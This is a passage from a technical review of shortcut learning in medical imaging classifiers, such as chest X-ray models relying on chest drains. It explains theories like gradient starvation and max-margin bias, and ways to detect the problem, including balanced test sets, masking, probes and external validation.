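Experiments on images suggest that a feature's size and clarity affect how available it is. The team drew pictures in which the colour of a circle was the shortcut and the colour of a square was the core feature. ResNet-18, a standard image network, relied more on the circle as its area grew, even when the circle was less predictive than the square. In photographs of birds, where the background was the potential shortcut, masking parts of the background or removing its colour made the networks classify by the bird more often. The size and clarity of the background also mattered when the researchers froze a pretrained encoder and trained only a new final layer. Freezing an encoder therefore does not prevent the problem, although pretraining seemed to reduce it.

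None of these images are medical, but the results plausibly apply to medical images too. A chest drain is a long, high-contrast object, while the edge of a small pneumothorax is a faint line. Zech and colleagues found that the features identifying a hospital cover an even larger area, spanning most of the X-ray. A network might therefore favour those features over a small patch of pneumonia even if both predicted the label equally well.

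### Simple patterns come first

Simplicity bias is the tendency of networks to rely on simple features when more complex ones are also useful. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, trace it to the earliest stage of training. They study a network with one hidden layer whose weights start close to zero. At first, its output is also close to zero, so every training example has about the same influence on the weight updates, and the hidden neurons hardly affect one another.

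During training, each neuron turns towards an input direction along which its response agrees strongly with the labels, averaged over all the training examples. The neuron grows roughly exponentially, at a rate that depends on the strength of this agreement, so neurons that find the best direction soon become much larger than the rest. Tsoy and Konstantinov prove that a few directions come to dominate the output, and that widening the hidden layer does not increase their number. The network could represent a far more complicated rule, but most of its neurons have little influence on the output.

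The proof for the early stages covers data of almost any form, but whether the direction that training favours is a shortcut depends on the data. A drain would be a strong candidate because one simple pattern detects it in many images, whereas collapsed lungs differ in size, position and shape.

Later stages are harder to analyse. Tsoy and Konstantinov show that for data in which no single straight boundary separates the classes, the bias can become stronger as the loss approaches zero. This result depends on an assumption about a four-neuron network, which they checked by experiment but did not prove. They suggest that features from the middle of training may transfer better to new tasks than those from the end, and found some support for this in experiments on composite images of digits and objects.

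### How a learned cue weakens the signal for the rest

A head start would do little harm if the network caught up with the core feature afterwards. The loss function makes that difficult. With cross-entropy, the push that one image gives to a weight $w_j$ in the final layer is

$$-\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_j} = (y - p)\, h_j$$

where $y$ is the label (1 for disease, 0 for none), $p$ is the model's score and $h_j$ is the $j$-th number in the image's representation. Early in training every score is near 0.5, so $y - p$ is about 0.5 for a sick patient. Once the network has learned to detect drains, a drained pneumothorax may score 0.99, and the factor shrinks to 0.01. The X-ray still shows the edge of the collapsed lung, but it now contributes one fiftieth as much to learning that edge.

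*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2018) gave the name gradient starvation to this effect, in which frequent features slow down the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) developed the idea into a general theory of why a network may learn only some of the predictive features in its data.

They illustrate it with points on a plane and a network of 500 hidden units. At first, no straight line separated the two classes, and the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. They then shifted the points slightly, so that the horizontal coordinate was just enough to separate the classes. The network now used almost only that coordinate, and its boundary ran very close to some of the points. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard methods against overfitting did not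 restore the curved boundary.

The theorem behind this example concerns two features, the first stronger than the second. A feature's strength $s$ reflects how prominent it is in the network's response to the training data. If $z_2^*$ is the network's response to the weaker feature at the end of training, then

$$\frac{d z_2^*}{d(s_1^2)} < 0$$

Strengthening the stronger feature makes the network use the weaker one less, even though the weaker one is just as informative as before. Pezeshki and colleagues prove this for two classes and two slightly overlapping features, in the limit where a wide network behaves like kernel regression. They point out that this effect, called gradient starvation, can also be useful. If the dominant feature remains reliable in practice, starvation keeps the network from fitting weaker patterns that would be noise.

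How badly a cue starves the core feature depends on how often the cue is wrong. Suppose that half of the patients are sick, that the cue agrees with the label in a share $q$ of the cases, and that the network has so far learned only the cue. The best it can do is give probability $q$ to whichever label the cue indicates. Its error is then $1 - q$ on an aligned case and $q$ on a misaligned one, which makes an average of

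$$q(1-q) + (1-q)q = 2q(1-q)$$

If the lung looks the same whether or not the shortcut matches the label, the training signal for learning the lung's appearance is proportional to the model's average error, the gap between its predicted probability and the true label. This error starts at 0.5. If drains appear in 75% of diseased and 25% of healthy cases, learning to use them lowers the error only to 0.375, so the signal keeps three quarters of its original strength. A cue that is right 99% of the time lowers it to 0.02. This simple calculation suggests that gradient starvation, in which learning one feature weakens the signal for learning others, matters less for drains than for the early COVID-19 datasets, where an image's source always determined its label.

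### Why a perfect core feature may not be enough

Misaligned cases, where the shortcut points to the wrong label, keep producing large gradients because the network gets them wrong. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows that a model can memorise these cases instead of learning the core feature, even when the core feature determines the label completely and the shortcut adds no information.

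Puli and colleagues' main example is a linear model with 300 inputs. One input, the core feature, equals the label. Another, the shortcut, agrees with the label 90% of the time but is ten times as large. The other 298 are random noise. They trained the model on 1,000 examples and tested it on data in which the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time. The model classified every training example correctly but fewer than 40% of the test examples. After 50,000 passes through the training data, it was still below chance on the test data, although the training loss had dropped to about one billionth.

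The model was about 90% accurate on new aligned cases but about 30% accurate on new misaligned ones, which shows that it had learned the shortcut. It was perfect on the misaligned training cases because it had found combinations of noise that happened to identify them. In the drain example, this would be like recognising each undrained pneumothorax by accidental details in its X-ray. A developer who checked the model's predictions on the training images would find no errors.

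Training favours the shortcut because of how cross-entropy treats correct answers. An example's margin is the model's output multiplied by the label, with the label written as +1 or −1, so a correct and confident answer has a large positive margin. Cross-entropy never reaches zero, so training on perfectly separable data keeps increasing the margins. Earlier mathematical work had shown that a linear model's weights approach the direction of the max-margin solution, which is the set of weights with the smallest norm (the square root of their summed squares) that gives every training example a margin of at least 1.

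This criterion favours large inputs. A weight of 1 on the core feature gives every example a margin of 1. Because the shortcut is ten times as large, a weight of only 0.1 on it gives the aligned cases the same margin. The misaligned cases then need further weights on the noise, but if there are few such cases and many noise inputs, the overall size of the weights can still be smaller than if the model used the core feature.

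Puli and colleagues prove that the max-margin solution depends more on the shortcut than on the core feature with high probability under four conditions:

- The training set is large enough.
- Fewer than a tenth of the cases are misaligned.
- The number of inputs is large compared with the number of misaligned cases.
- The shortcut is large enough relative to the core feature.

The result also holds for some models with fewer parameters than training examples, which rules out the common explanation that memorisation requires an oversized model. The proof covers only linear models of this artificial kind, but the team saw the same behaviour in neural networks trained on similar data.

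The 75/25 drain example falls outside the theorem because a quarter of its cases are misaligned. It also lacks a perfect core feature. Puli and colleagues study tasks in which the image determines the label, such as identifying hair colour. Some radiological findings come close to that. But many labels come from reports, and a small pneumothorax can be invisible on an X-ray taken with the patient lying down, so even the optimal classifier would use the drain.

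### A network that learns the shortcut first

The theories so far describe linear models, networks that behave like kernels, or training without a designated shortcut. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) analyse a two-layer nonlinear network trained in the ordinary way with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual form of gradient descent on small batches. They prove what happens to a shortcut feature and a core feature during training.

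Each example consists of $d$ numbers, all +1 or −1. The label is the exclusive or (XOR) of the first two, which is +1 if they differ and −1 if they are equal. Neither number predicts the label by itself, so the network has to learn the combination. The third number is the shortcut, which equals the label except in a share $\lambda$ of the cases, and the remaining numbers are noise. In the drain example, $\lambda$ corresponds to the proportion of misaligned cases.

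LaBonte and Muthukumar divide training into phases. In a very short opening phase, the neurons' output weights and their weights on the shortcut come to match in sign. The weights on the shortcut then grow exponentially. The weights on the core feature can grow at a similar relative rate, but each step also adds a fixed amount to both, and that amount is $\sqrt{d}$ times smaller for the core feature, which gives the shortcut a large head start. By the end of this phase, the network's answers follow the shortcut on almost all inputs.

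The final phase takes up most of training. Once the aligned cases have large margins, they contribute little gradient, so the shortcut grows more slowly. The core feature slows far more, because its growth shrinks exponentially as the shortcut gets stronger. This is a nonlinear effect similar to gradient starvation.

At the end of training, accuracy approaches 100% on aligned cases and 0% on misaligned ones as $d$ increases. By then the network has seen roughly as many examples as it would need to learn the core feature, the XOR rule, if the shortcut were absent, so the shortcut prevents the network from learning that feature in that time.

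The theorem holds only under demanding conditions. The proportion of misaligned cases must shrink towards zero faster than $1/\log d$ as the number of inputs $d$ grows. The initial weights and the learning rate must be small, the hidden layer must be neither too narrow nor too wide, and the batches must be large. Each batch must also consist of new examples, whereas developers of medical models train on the same images many times.

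For a fixed proportion of misaligned cases, LaBonte and Muthukumar offer simulations but only a partial analysis. In a run with 100 inputs and 10% of cases misaligned, the core feature stayed suppressed. When the proportion was large enough, some neurons learned the XOR rule later in training, and the network could then classify both aligned and misaligned cases correctly, but other neurons still carried the shortcut.

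Their analysis of this situation simplifies the network to a single neuron. Once the shortcut has reached its final strength, the core feature grows at the rate

$$R(\lambda) = 2\lambda(1-\lambda)\,\ln\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$$

The factor $2\lambda(1-\lambda)$ is the same average error as in the starvation calculation above. The rate is 0.41 for $\lambda = 0.25$ (the drain split), 0.09 when 1% of cases are misaligned, and 0.014 when 0.1% are. If this simplified picture is right, a network trained on the drain data would learn the lung evidence after some delay, but it would need about thirty times as long if only one case in a thousand were misaligned. Developers usually stop training well before that.

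### Whether large margins are to blame

Puli and colleagues conclude that seeking large margins is unsuitable for tasks with a perfect core feature, and propose loss functions that encourage equal margins on all examples instead. In their linear example, a model with equal margins must depend on the core feature alone, so there is some hope that a different loss function could solve much of the problem.

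Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, argue that margins are not the only cause. NTK stands for neural tangent kernel, the fixed similarity measure that describes a very wide network in training. The kernel breaks the network's output into components called eigenfunctions, each with an eigenvalue that sets how fast the network learns it. The error in a component with eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ shrinks in proportion to $e^{-\eta \lambda_i t}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $t$ is time. (This $\lambda_i$ has nothing to do with the share of misaligned cases.)

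Lim and colleagues analyse linear networks on data that fall into clusters, with the aligned cases in large clusters and the misaligned ones in small clusters. Components that point towards large clusters have larger eigenvalues, so the network learns them first. They can also keep more influence after training has finished. If the cluster centres are at right angles to each other and at distance 1 from the origin, the final weight on a cluster that holds a share $\pi$ of the data has the size

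$$|w| = \frac{\pi}{V + \pi}$$

where $V$ is the average variance within the clusters. With aligned clusters of 45% each, misaligned clusters of 5% each and $V = 0.5$, the weights are 0.47 and 0.09. If the cases within each cluster were nearly identical, $V$ would be close to zero and both weights would be close to 1. On this account, the imbalance that remains after training comes from the combination of unequal cluster sizes and variation between cases.

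These weights result from training with squared error, a loss that does not reward ever larger margins. Pezeshki and colleagues had proposed cross-entropy with a penalty on large outputs as a remedy for gradient starvation. Lim and colleagues prove that as this penalty becomes very strong, the balance between the components approaches the one that squared error produces. If the shortcut dominates under squared error, it still dominates when the penalty keeps the margins small.

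This does not contradict the theorem of Puli and colleagues, because the data differ. In their example, one input equals the label exactly, so a rule that uses only this input gives every case the same margin. In the clustered data, the cases vary, and no linear rule can give them all the same margin. Medical images are more like the clustered data, since a collapsed lung can be obvious in one patient and barely visible in the next. Equal margins may therefore help less in medicine than in the cleanest examples.

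The kernel argument also has a weakness. Its formula describes the best linear fit to the data under squared error, so some of the dominance it shows is optimal for a model that can only add up its inputs, and is not necessarily over-reliance as Hermann and colleagues define it. They provide stronger evidence against blaming margins alone, because they also trained models with squared error and still found a bias after subtracting the optimal classifier's reliance.

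For real networks, the kernel account has only experimental support. Lim and colleagues found that shortcut labels in photographs of birds and celebrities matched the fast-learning components of a ResNet-18 better than the true labels did. But this is less surprising given that they identified the shortcut labels by inspecting the network's predictions, so the labels were chosen to resemble its output.

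### When more data helps

Developers often respond to a disappointing model by collecting more images. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, predict when this will move a network away from a shortcut. They treat learning as an attempt to describe the training labels in as few bits as possible. The description has two parts, the model itself and the corrections needed where the model's predictions are uncertain or wrong. For $N$ training examples its length is

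$$L + N c$$

where $L$ is the number of bits that describe the model and $c$ is the average number of bits per label that remain. A simple rule has a small $L$, and an accurate rule has a small $c$. With few examples the simple rule gives the shorter description. A more complex core feature takes over once there are more than

$$N^* = \frac{L_{\text{core}} - L_{\text{shortcut}}}{c_{\text{shortcut}} - c_{\text{core}}}$$

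examples. A cue that matches the label in 75% of cases leaves about 0.81 bits per label, and a perfect core feature leaves none. If describing the core feature took 10,000 bits more than describing the shortcut, the change would come at about 12,300 images. The 10,000 bits are an invented figure, but they show why a subtle sign of disease may require a large dataset even when it is perfectly reliable.

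One test of the idea used coloured handwritten digits. The task was to tell whether a digit was at least 5, and the colour matched the answer in 75% of cases. As predicted, small networks relied on colour when trained on few examples and on shape when trained on many.

In a second experiment, more data had the opposite effect. The images showed coloured digits from two artificial environments, comparable to two hospitals. The link between colour and label was reversed between the environments, so colour alone could not predict the label. The digit's shape predicted it correctly 85% of the time. Each image also contained one of 100 small patterns that revealed its environment, and a network that had memorised these patterns could use the colour to get every label right. The networks relied on shape when trained on a moderate amount of data, but switched to the patterns and colour when trained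 on a large amount. That combination would fail in any new environment.

Across all the variations, the predicted and observed switching points correlated closely (0.976). The prediction is not fully independent of network behaviour, however, because Marty and colleagues estimate a model's description length from how many examples a network needs to learn the feature in isolation. The results show that such measurements predict which feature a network will use when several are present, but they don't explain why one feature is easier to learn than another. The networks had two hidden layers and saw images of 32 by 32 pixels. The candidate models also used either one set of features or another, whereas real networks often blend them and shift gradually.

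The two experiments suggest that adding more images from the same sources can make a medical model rely less on simple shortcuts but more on complicated ones. An X-ray model trained on only a few hundred diseased cases, like the one for hip fractures, may rely on the scanner partly because it has too little data to learn what a fracture looks like. A model trained on a huge collection from many hospitals may have enough data to learn each hospital's signature and the habits that go with it.

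In the original drain example, more data would not remove the shortcut, because the evidence in the lung is imperfect and the drain supplies information that the lung does not. The shortest description of the X-rays' labels would include the drain however many X-rays the archive contained, as long as drains and diagnoses occurred together in the same proportions.

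## Why ordinary tests miss the shortcut

Training the classifier on more images from the same archive would not stop it from using the drain, and testing it on held-out images from that archive does not reveal the problem.

### A random test set rewards the shortcut

When a developer randomly splits a pool of X-rays into training and test sets, chest drains accompany collapsed lungs about equally often in both, so a classifier that relies on the drains can score well on the test. Such a test can detect that a classifier has memorised its training images, but not that it uses a shortcut that works throughout the pool. A larger test set only gives a more precise estimate of the same inflated score.

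The idealised drain example, with drains in 75% of sick and 25% of healthy patients, shows how large the distortion can be. The optimal classifier's AUROC of 0.84 is an average over these pairs of one sick and one healthy patient:

| Sick patient / healthy patient | AUROC in these pairs | Share of pairs, random test set | Share of pairs, balanced test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drain / no drain | 0.99 | 56.25% | 25% |
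| Both or neither have a drain | 0.73 | 37.5% | 50% |
| No drain / drain | 0.12 | 6.25% | 25% |
| **AUROC over all pairs** | | **0.84** | **0.64** |

The pairs that the classifier usually gets wrong make up only a sixteenth of the random test set. A classifier that ignored drains would score 0.73 on both test sets, lower than the drain-based classifier on the random set and higher on the balanced one. Developers also use held-out images to choose between versions of a model and to decide when to stop training, so a random split can lead them to keep the version that relies most on the shortcut.

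Real networks behave the same way, as *Invisible Shortcuts* shows on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. The team gave each category its own JPEG compression settings and trained networks on versions of the collection in which a growing share of photographs followed this assignment. As the share grew, accuracy rose on test photographs that followed the same assignment and fell on the original test photographs. In a medical example, Brown and colleagues exaggerated the age difference between patients with and without effusion. The average AUROC rose from 0.882 to 0.901, even though performance now varied far more with the patient's age.

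### Comparing patients with and without the cue

The simplest remedy is to report the score separately for patients with and without the suspected cue. In a study by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, a radiologist reviewed the errors of a DenseNet-121 on NIH-CXR14, noticed that many of the missed pneumothoraces had no chest drain, and then labelled the drains in the test set. The AUROC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. If the healthy images were the same in each comparison, the reported 80% share of cases with drains would give an overall AUROC of about 0.91 rather than 0.87, but the gap between cases with and without drains is too large for this discrepancy to matter much.

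Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues found that their classifiers scored higher on CheXpert cases with chest drains than on those without, and that more training data only slightly narrowed the gap. The gap was 10 points with 4,000 images for training and validation, and 8 points with 24,000. The same classifiers had a larger gap on NIH-CXR14, where they scored 0.81 on cases with drains and 0.66 on cases without.

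However, none of the healthy X-rays in these test sets showed a drain. The tests therefore left out the pairs in the bottom row of the table, where the sick patient has no drain and the healthy one does. They could not measure how often the classifiers wrongly flag a healed lung with the drain still in place, and they probably understate the harm the shortcut can do.

A gap between subgroups can also arise without any shortcut. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a hip fracture model that found 98% of fractures overall but only 90% of the subtle ones, which are harder to see. Showing that a shortcut caused a gap therefore also requires an experiment that changes the cue or its correlation with the diagnosis.

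Subgroup tests also require someone to record the cue. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that the groups in which a model fails often do not match the patient information developers have. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) adds that subgroup tests based on recorded categories miss failures caused by unrecorded properties of the image signal.

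Clustering can help when labels are missing. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues grouped the pneumothorax images by how the classifier represented them and compared error rates between the groups. Drains appeared in 84% of the images in the low-error group but only 17% in the high-error group, so someone comparing the two groups would have had a good chance of noticing them. The same method failed on bone and joint X-rays, where metal implants appeared in 29% of one group and 26% of the other. Clustering finds only groups that the classifier's representations already separate, and a person still has to recognise what the images in a group have in common.

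### Breaking the correlation in the test set

Instead of comparing subgroups, a developer can build a test set in which the cue no longer predicts the disease. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) does this for drains. The team trained on X-rays with the 75/25 split and tested on equal numbers of all four combinations of drain and pneumothorax. Labels were again the difficulty. A neural network labelled the drains in CheXpert, and the team kept only the images on which its scores were most extreme. This reduces labelling errors but probably also removes images with faint or partly hidden drains.

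Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, used this approach to study shortcuts based on age, sex, treatment and image processing. They used data from 1,296 patients with acute respiratory failure at one large hospital, where at least two clinicians had reviewed each patient's chart and X-rays to judge the cause. In one experiment, they resampled the training and validation sets so that heart failure was unusually common among patients over 63. The test set did not have this skew.

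A classifier trained in the ordinary way had an AUROC of 0.66 on that test set (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 0.77). The team also trained an encoder to detect pneumonia in data without the skew, froze it, and trained only a new final layer on the skewed heart failure data. This second classifier scored 0.84 on the same images (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.92), so a lack of evidence of heart failure in the images does not explain the first one's low score. The confidence intervals are wide, so the size of the difference is uncertain. When the skew was extreme, the classifiers often predicted the attribute instead of the diagnosis.

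Deliberately skewing the training data shows how a classifier responds to a correlation of a chosen strength, but not how much a classifier trained on the hospital's natural data relies on age. A developer can measure that by resampling only the test set, provided the archive contains enough cases that go against the correlation. These cases are rarest when the correlation is strongest, which is also when the test is most needed. Editing the cue in the image, as tools like *RoentMod* do, avoids this shortage, but the accuracy of the test then depends on how realistic the edits are.

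### Hiding the disease

All of these tests require researchers to suspect a particular shortcut in advance, but for masking they only need to know where the disease should be visible. If a classifier can still diagnose a lung disease after someone has blacked out the lungs, it must be using something else.

In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) tried this on 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest. They trained classifiers for five conditions on the full images, on images without the lungs, and on images showing only the lungs. Since the outline of the blacked-out area can reveal the shape of the lungs, they also made versions that removed or kept the whole rectangle around the lungs.

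Classifiers trained and tested without that rectangle still reached an AUROC of at least 0.74 for pneumonia. A simple model that used only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam scored 0.60, so these three facts do not explain the result. A radiology resident who looked at a small sample of images with the lungs removed found only 2 of 35 instances of disease. One of the two was an enlarged heart, which remains visible when only the lungs are masked.

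Classifiers can succeed when trained on images without lungs, which shows that predictive information exists outside the lungs, but an ordinary classifier might ignore it. Sourget and colleagues therefore also used masked images to test classifiers trained on full ones. For all five conditions, these classifiers did better without the lungs than with only the lungs. This is stronger evidence that classifiers rely on information outside the lungs, but part of the difference may come from the masking itself. Lungs on a black background look unlike anything the classifiers saw in training, and scores improved considerably when the whole rectangle around the lungs was visible. Some legitimate evidence, such as fluid in an effusion, also lies near the edge of the lungs.

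On NIH-CXR14, the classifiers trained on images without lungs dropped to between 0.51 and 0.63, so most of what they had learned was probably specific to PadChest.

Masking cannot detect a shortcut inside the diseased region, as the team's second experiment shows. Doctors diagnose glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve, partly from the optic disc, the spot where the nerve leaves the eye. They look at the proportions of structures within the disc, since its overall size is not a sign of glaucoma. On 1,345 eye photographs, classifiers trained without the disc had an AUROC close to chance (0.58, or 0.44 without the surrounding rectangle), while those trained on the disc alone scored 0.78. These scores suggest that the classifiers relied on the disc, as they should. But when the team slightly enlarged the visible area around the disc for only one of the two groups of patients, the AUROC of the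 disc-only classifiers rose to 1.0, because they used the size of that area to tell the groups apart.

### When a cue is encoded but not used

Another common test uses a linear probe to look for the cue inside the model. Jabbour and colleagues showed that networks can learn to predict sex from a chest X-ray with an AUROC of 0.96, so a successful probe for sex is unsurprising.

A simplified calculation shows why a successful probe is not proof of reliance. Suppose that a drain shifts the representation by the same list of numbers $v$ in every image, and that the final layer multiplies the representation by the weights $w$. Adding a drain then changes the diagnosis by

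$$\text{change in log-odds} = w \cdot v$$

For example, a representation might have just two numbers, with $v = (0, 3)$. If the weights are $w = (2, 0)$, the product $w \cdot v$ is zero, so the drain does not affect the diagnosis. If they are $w = (2, 1)$, the drain adds 3 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds of disease by about 20. A probe for the drain gives the same result in both cases, because it is trained on the representation and never uses $w$.

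Inferring from a failed probe that the model does not rely strongly on the drain is safer than inferring from a successful one that it does. If the drain changes the score, the score carries information about the drain, and a probe on the last representation should be able to find it. A careful probe that fails there is reasonable evidence against strong reliance, although noise could hide a weak effect.

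A probe may succeed without finding the cue, because patients with a drain are more often sick and the probe can partly predict the drain from signs of the disease. *ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026), a software toolkit for detecting shortcuts in representations, therefore looks for information about an attribute that remains once the diagnosis is known. This removes the influence of the disease, but it still measures only whether the representation encodes the attribute, not whether the model uses it.

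To test whether a model relies on an attribute it encodes, Brown and colleagues varied how strongly the model encoded it. They gave an effusion classifier a second output that predicted age. By scaling the gradient from this output up or down, or reversing its sign, they could make the encoder keep more or less information about age. They trained 125 classifiers, five at each of 25 settings, and tested whether those that encoded age more strongly also performed more unevenly across ages.

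In the original data, patients with effusion were about three years older on average than those without, and the rank correlation between age encoding and unevenness was 0.22. The correlation rose to 0.67 when the team exaggerated the age difference, and was not significant when they removed it. The method also detected that classifiers for an enlarged heart used race as a shortcut. Some of the classifiers that encoded race less were fairer and performed as well as the original.

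Acne gave a different result. Patients with acne in a skin disease dataset were on average 18.6 years younger than the others, the model encoded age strongly, and its performance varied greatly with age. But changing how strongly the model encoded age did not significantly change this unevenness, and Brown and colleagues concluded that shortcut learning was apparently not the cause. That conclusion is uncertain because the correlation for acne was 0.18 with a p-value of 0.07, hardly different from the 0.22 that counted as evidence of a shortcut for effusion. Strong encoding of age, a skewed dataset and uneven performance do not together prove that the model relied on age, but these results don't rule it out.

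The method also requires labels for the attribute and the ability to retrain the model many times, so a hospital cannot apply it to software it has bought. Brown and colleagues use a narrower definition of a shortcut, which counts an attribute's effect only if it makes performance more uneven and does not improve it much. Under this definition, a model's use of a drain might not count as a shortcut if it raises the AUROC considerably.

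### Testing at other hospitals

Nobody has to identify the cue before running an external test, like the one in Indiana that exposed the shortcut in Zech and colleagues' pneumonia model. The test can still miss a cue such as the drain, which may be linked to the disease in much the same way at the new hospital. A drop in the score is also hard to interpret, because hospitals differ in their patients and labelling as well as in the cues.

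In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether correcting shortcuts based on age, sex and race at one hospital also works elsewhere. They trained 3,456 chest X-ray models on data from Boston, using ordinary training and five methods meant to reduce spurious correlations or improve generalisation. They then measured the fairness gap, the difference between groups of patients in how often a model misses disease, on the Boston data and on five other collections.

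In Boston, several methods closed much of the gap with little loss of AUROC. Models with a higher AUROC in Boston also tended to have a higher one elsewhere, but fairness carried over less consistently. In 5 of 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient attribute, the models that were fairer in Boston were less fair elsewhere, and in another 3 the relationship was positive but weak. For effusion and age, fairness in Boston and fairness elsewhere were almost perfectly correlated (0.98). A correction can therefore work at other hospitals, but testing it at the original hospital does not show whether it will.

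In one of their examples, a model trained on CheXpert to recognise X-rays without any abnormality was almost equally likely to call a sick man or a sick woman healthy. On the Boston data, which came from a hospital new to the model, this error became 3.9 percentage points more common for women but only 0.8 points more common for men.

The preprint of the study, *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023), also compares ways of choosing a model when only data from the original hospital, in Boston, are available. The team first discarded models with a poor AUROC. Across 42 combinations of external dataset, diagnosis and attribute, choosing the model that encoded the attribute least gave smaller average fairness gaps than choosing the model that was fairest on the Boston data. The 42 results share models and data, so they are weaker evidence than 42 independent tests would be.

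This is compatible with the finding by Brown and colleagues that encoding is a poor guide to fairness, because the two teams made different comparisons. Yang and colleagues compared models trained for the same task on the same data and found that stronger encoding often went with larger gaps. Brown and colleagues found the same pattern in their exaggerated data. Encoding was a poor guide when they compared models trained on different datasets, because the same amount of information about age can be harmless in one dataset but serve as a shortcut in another. A developer can reasonably use encoding to choose between versions of a model, but no fixed level of encoding separates safe models from unsafe ones.

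### Large pretrained encoders

Models built on large pretrained encoders, often called foundation models, can still learn shortcuts. If the frozen encoder encodes the cue, the new final layer can use it.

The training signal shows how the new layer picks it up. For one image, the push on a weight is $(y - p)\,h_j$, as before. If the weights start at zero, every score $p$ is 0.5, and with equal numbers of sick and healthy patients the average push is

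$$\tfrac{1}{4}\left(\bar{h}_j^{\,\text{sick}} - \bar{h}_j^{\,\text{healthy}}\right)$$

where the bars denote averages over the two groups. Suppose that $h_j$ is 3 when the X-ray shows a drain and 0 otherwise. With drains in 75% of sick and 25% of healthy patients, the averages are 2.25 and 0.75, and the weight starts to grow at a rate of 0.375. If drains were equally common in both groups, there would be no initial push at all. The encoder is the same in both cases, so it is the new training data that determine whether the final layer begins to use the drain.

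Freezing the encoder prevents it from learning cues from the new data. This may be why freezing worked for Jabbour and colleagues, whose encoder had learned to detect pneumonia from data without the age skew. Freezing offers less protection when the encoder was pretrained on data with its own correlations.

In August 2026, Pedersen and colleagues studied MedCLIP, an encoder pretrained on chest X-rays and medical reports. They froze it, attached 17 linear probes at different depths and trained each one to detect pneumothorax on NIH-CXR14. The last probe had an AUROC of 0.840 for patients with drains and 0.812 for those without. This gap is much smaller than the one Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found, but it may be a poor measure of how much the probe relies on drains. AUROC measures how often a classifier scores a sick patient above a healthy one. The published counts suggest that each subgroup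 contained both sick and healthy patients, all with the same drain status, so the drain could not help the probe tell them apart.

The team's other evidence is how confident the probes were at each depth of the network. Their confidence rose sharply in the last few blocks, where earlier experiments had found signs of small, localised shortcuts such as an artificial red square. Among healthy patients, the probes were more confident for those with a drain. But confidence here means the distance of the score from 0.5, so a confident error counts the same as a confident correct answer. One would also expect a complex sign of disease to become readable in the late layers. The results are therefore consistent with a drain shortcut but do not establish one. There is clearer evidence that the probes were poorly calibrated and overconfident, a problem that few developers would notice. In the review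 by Phuntsho and colleagues, only 10 of 705 studies of adapted foundation models reported evidence on calibration or uncertainty.

*Invisible Shortcuts*, also from August 2026, offers a better-controlled test, although on everyday photographs. To test whether frozen encoders retain traces of the camera and of image processing, the team trained linear probes to read those traces. To test whether the traces interfere with classification, they classified each photograph by its nearest neighbours in the representation. In one condition, only photographs of the same category shared the compression settings of the photograph being classified, and in the other, only photographs of different categories did. The difference in accuracy shows how much the compression affects the result when the content stays the same.

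Encoders pretrained on the larger version of ImageNet, where compression and category were more strongly correlated, encoded more of these traces and showed more interference. Correlating only JPEG settings with category also made networks better at encoding resizing and camera make. Many medical models, including those of Yang and colleagues, start from encoders pretrained on ImageNet, so they can inherit this sensitivity.

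In pathology, the corresponding cue is the medical centre, because hospitals differ in how they stain and scan tissue. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) introduced a robustness index to measure how strongly this affects an encoder. PathoROB, a benchmark built around the index, covers 28 biological classes from 34 centres, according to *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026). As *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) sets out, the index is calculated from the images whose representations lie closest to a given image:

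$$RI = \frac{\sum_i SO_i}{\sum_i (SO_i + OS_i)}$$

$SO_i$ is the number of neighbours of image $i$ with the same biological class but from another centre, and $OS_i$ is the number with another class but from the same centre. The index ignores all other neighbours, because they do not show whether class or centre matters more. If a tumour image has $SO_i = 10$ and $OS_i = 15$, it contributes 10 out of 25, or 0.4, so the centre has more influence than the tissue.

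The 2025 paper scored encoders on a scale where 1 means that biology and medical centre have equal influence. Only Virchow2 scored above 1, and all the encoders compared represented the medical centre to a large extent. Images clustered more clearly by centre than by type of tissue or cancer.

These distances are evidence that the encoder captures which hospital a slide came from. How much that matters depends on what a developer builds on top of the encoder. A search tool that retrieves the most similar slides uses the distances directly, so it will tend to return slides from the same hospital. A linear final layer could ignore the hospital, and using it would do little to improve predictions if every hospital contributes the same mix of diagnoses.

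Current encoders also retain information about patient characteristics. Cajas and colleagues found signs of sex, age and race in all seven encoders they tested on CheXpert, but the evidence is weaker than the headline counts suggest. Three of their 13 detectors gave false positives on artificial data with no shortcut, and only 3 to 5 of the other 10 flagged sex. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports that a leading chest X-ray model missed disease more often in women, younger patients and Black patients, and that its gaps between groups were larger than radiologists'. The model also encoded race far more accurately than radiologists could recognise it, but showing that this encoding caused the gaps would require an intervention like that of Brown and colleagues.

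## What a saliency map computes, and why it leaves the model unchanged

Subgroup scores, balanced test sets and tests at other hospitals show how a classifier performs on groups of patients, but not which part of a particular X-ray produced its score. A saliency map is meant to show this, and making one takes only the trained model and the image. Several formulas produce such maps, and each measures something slightly different, so two maps of the same X-ray can disagree even if neither contains a mistake.

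### The gradient and its variants

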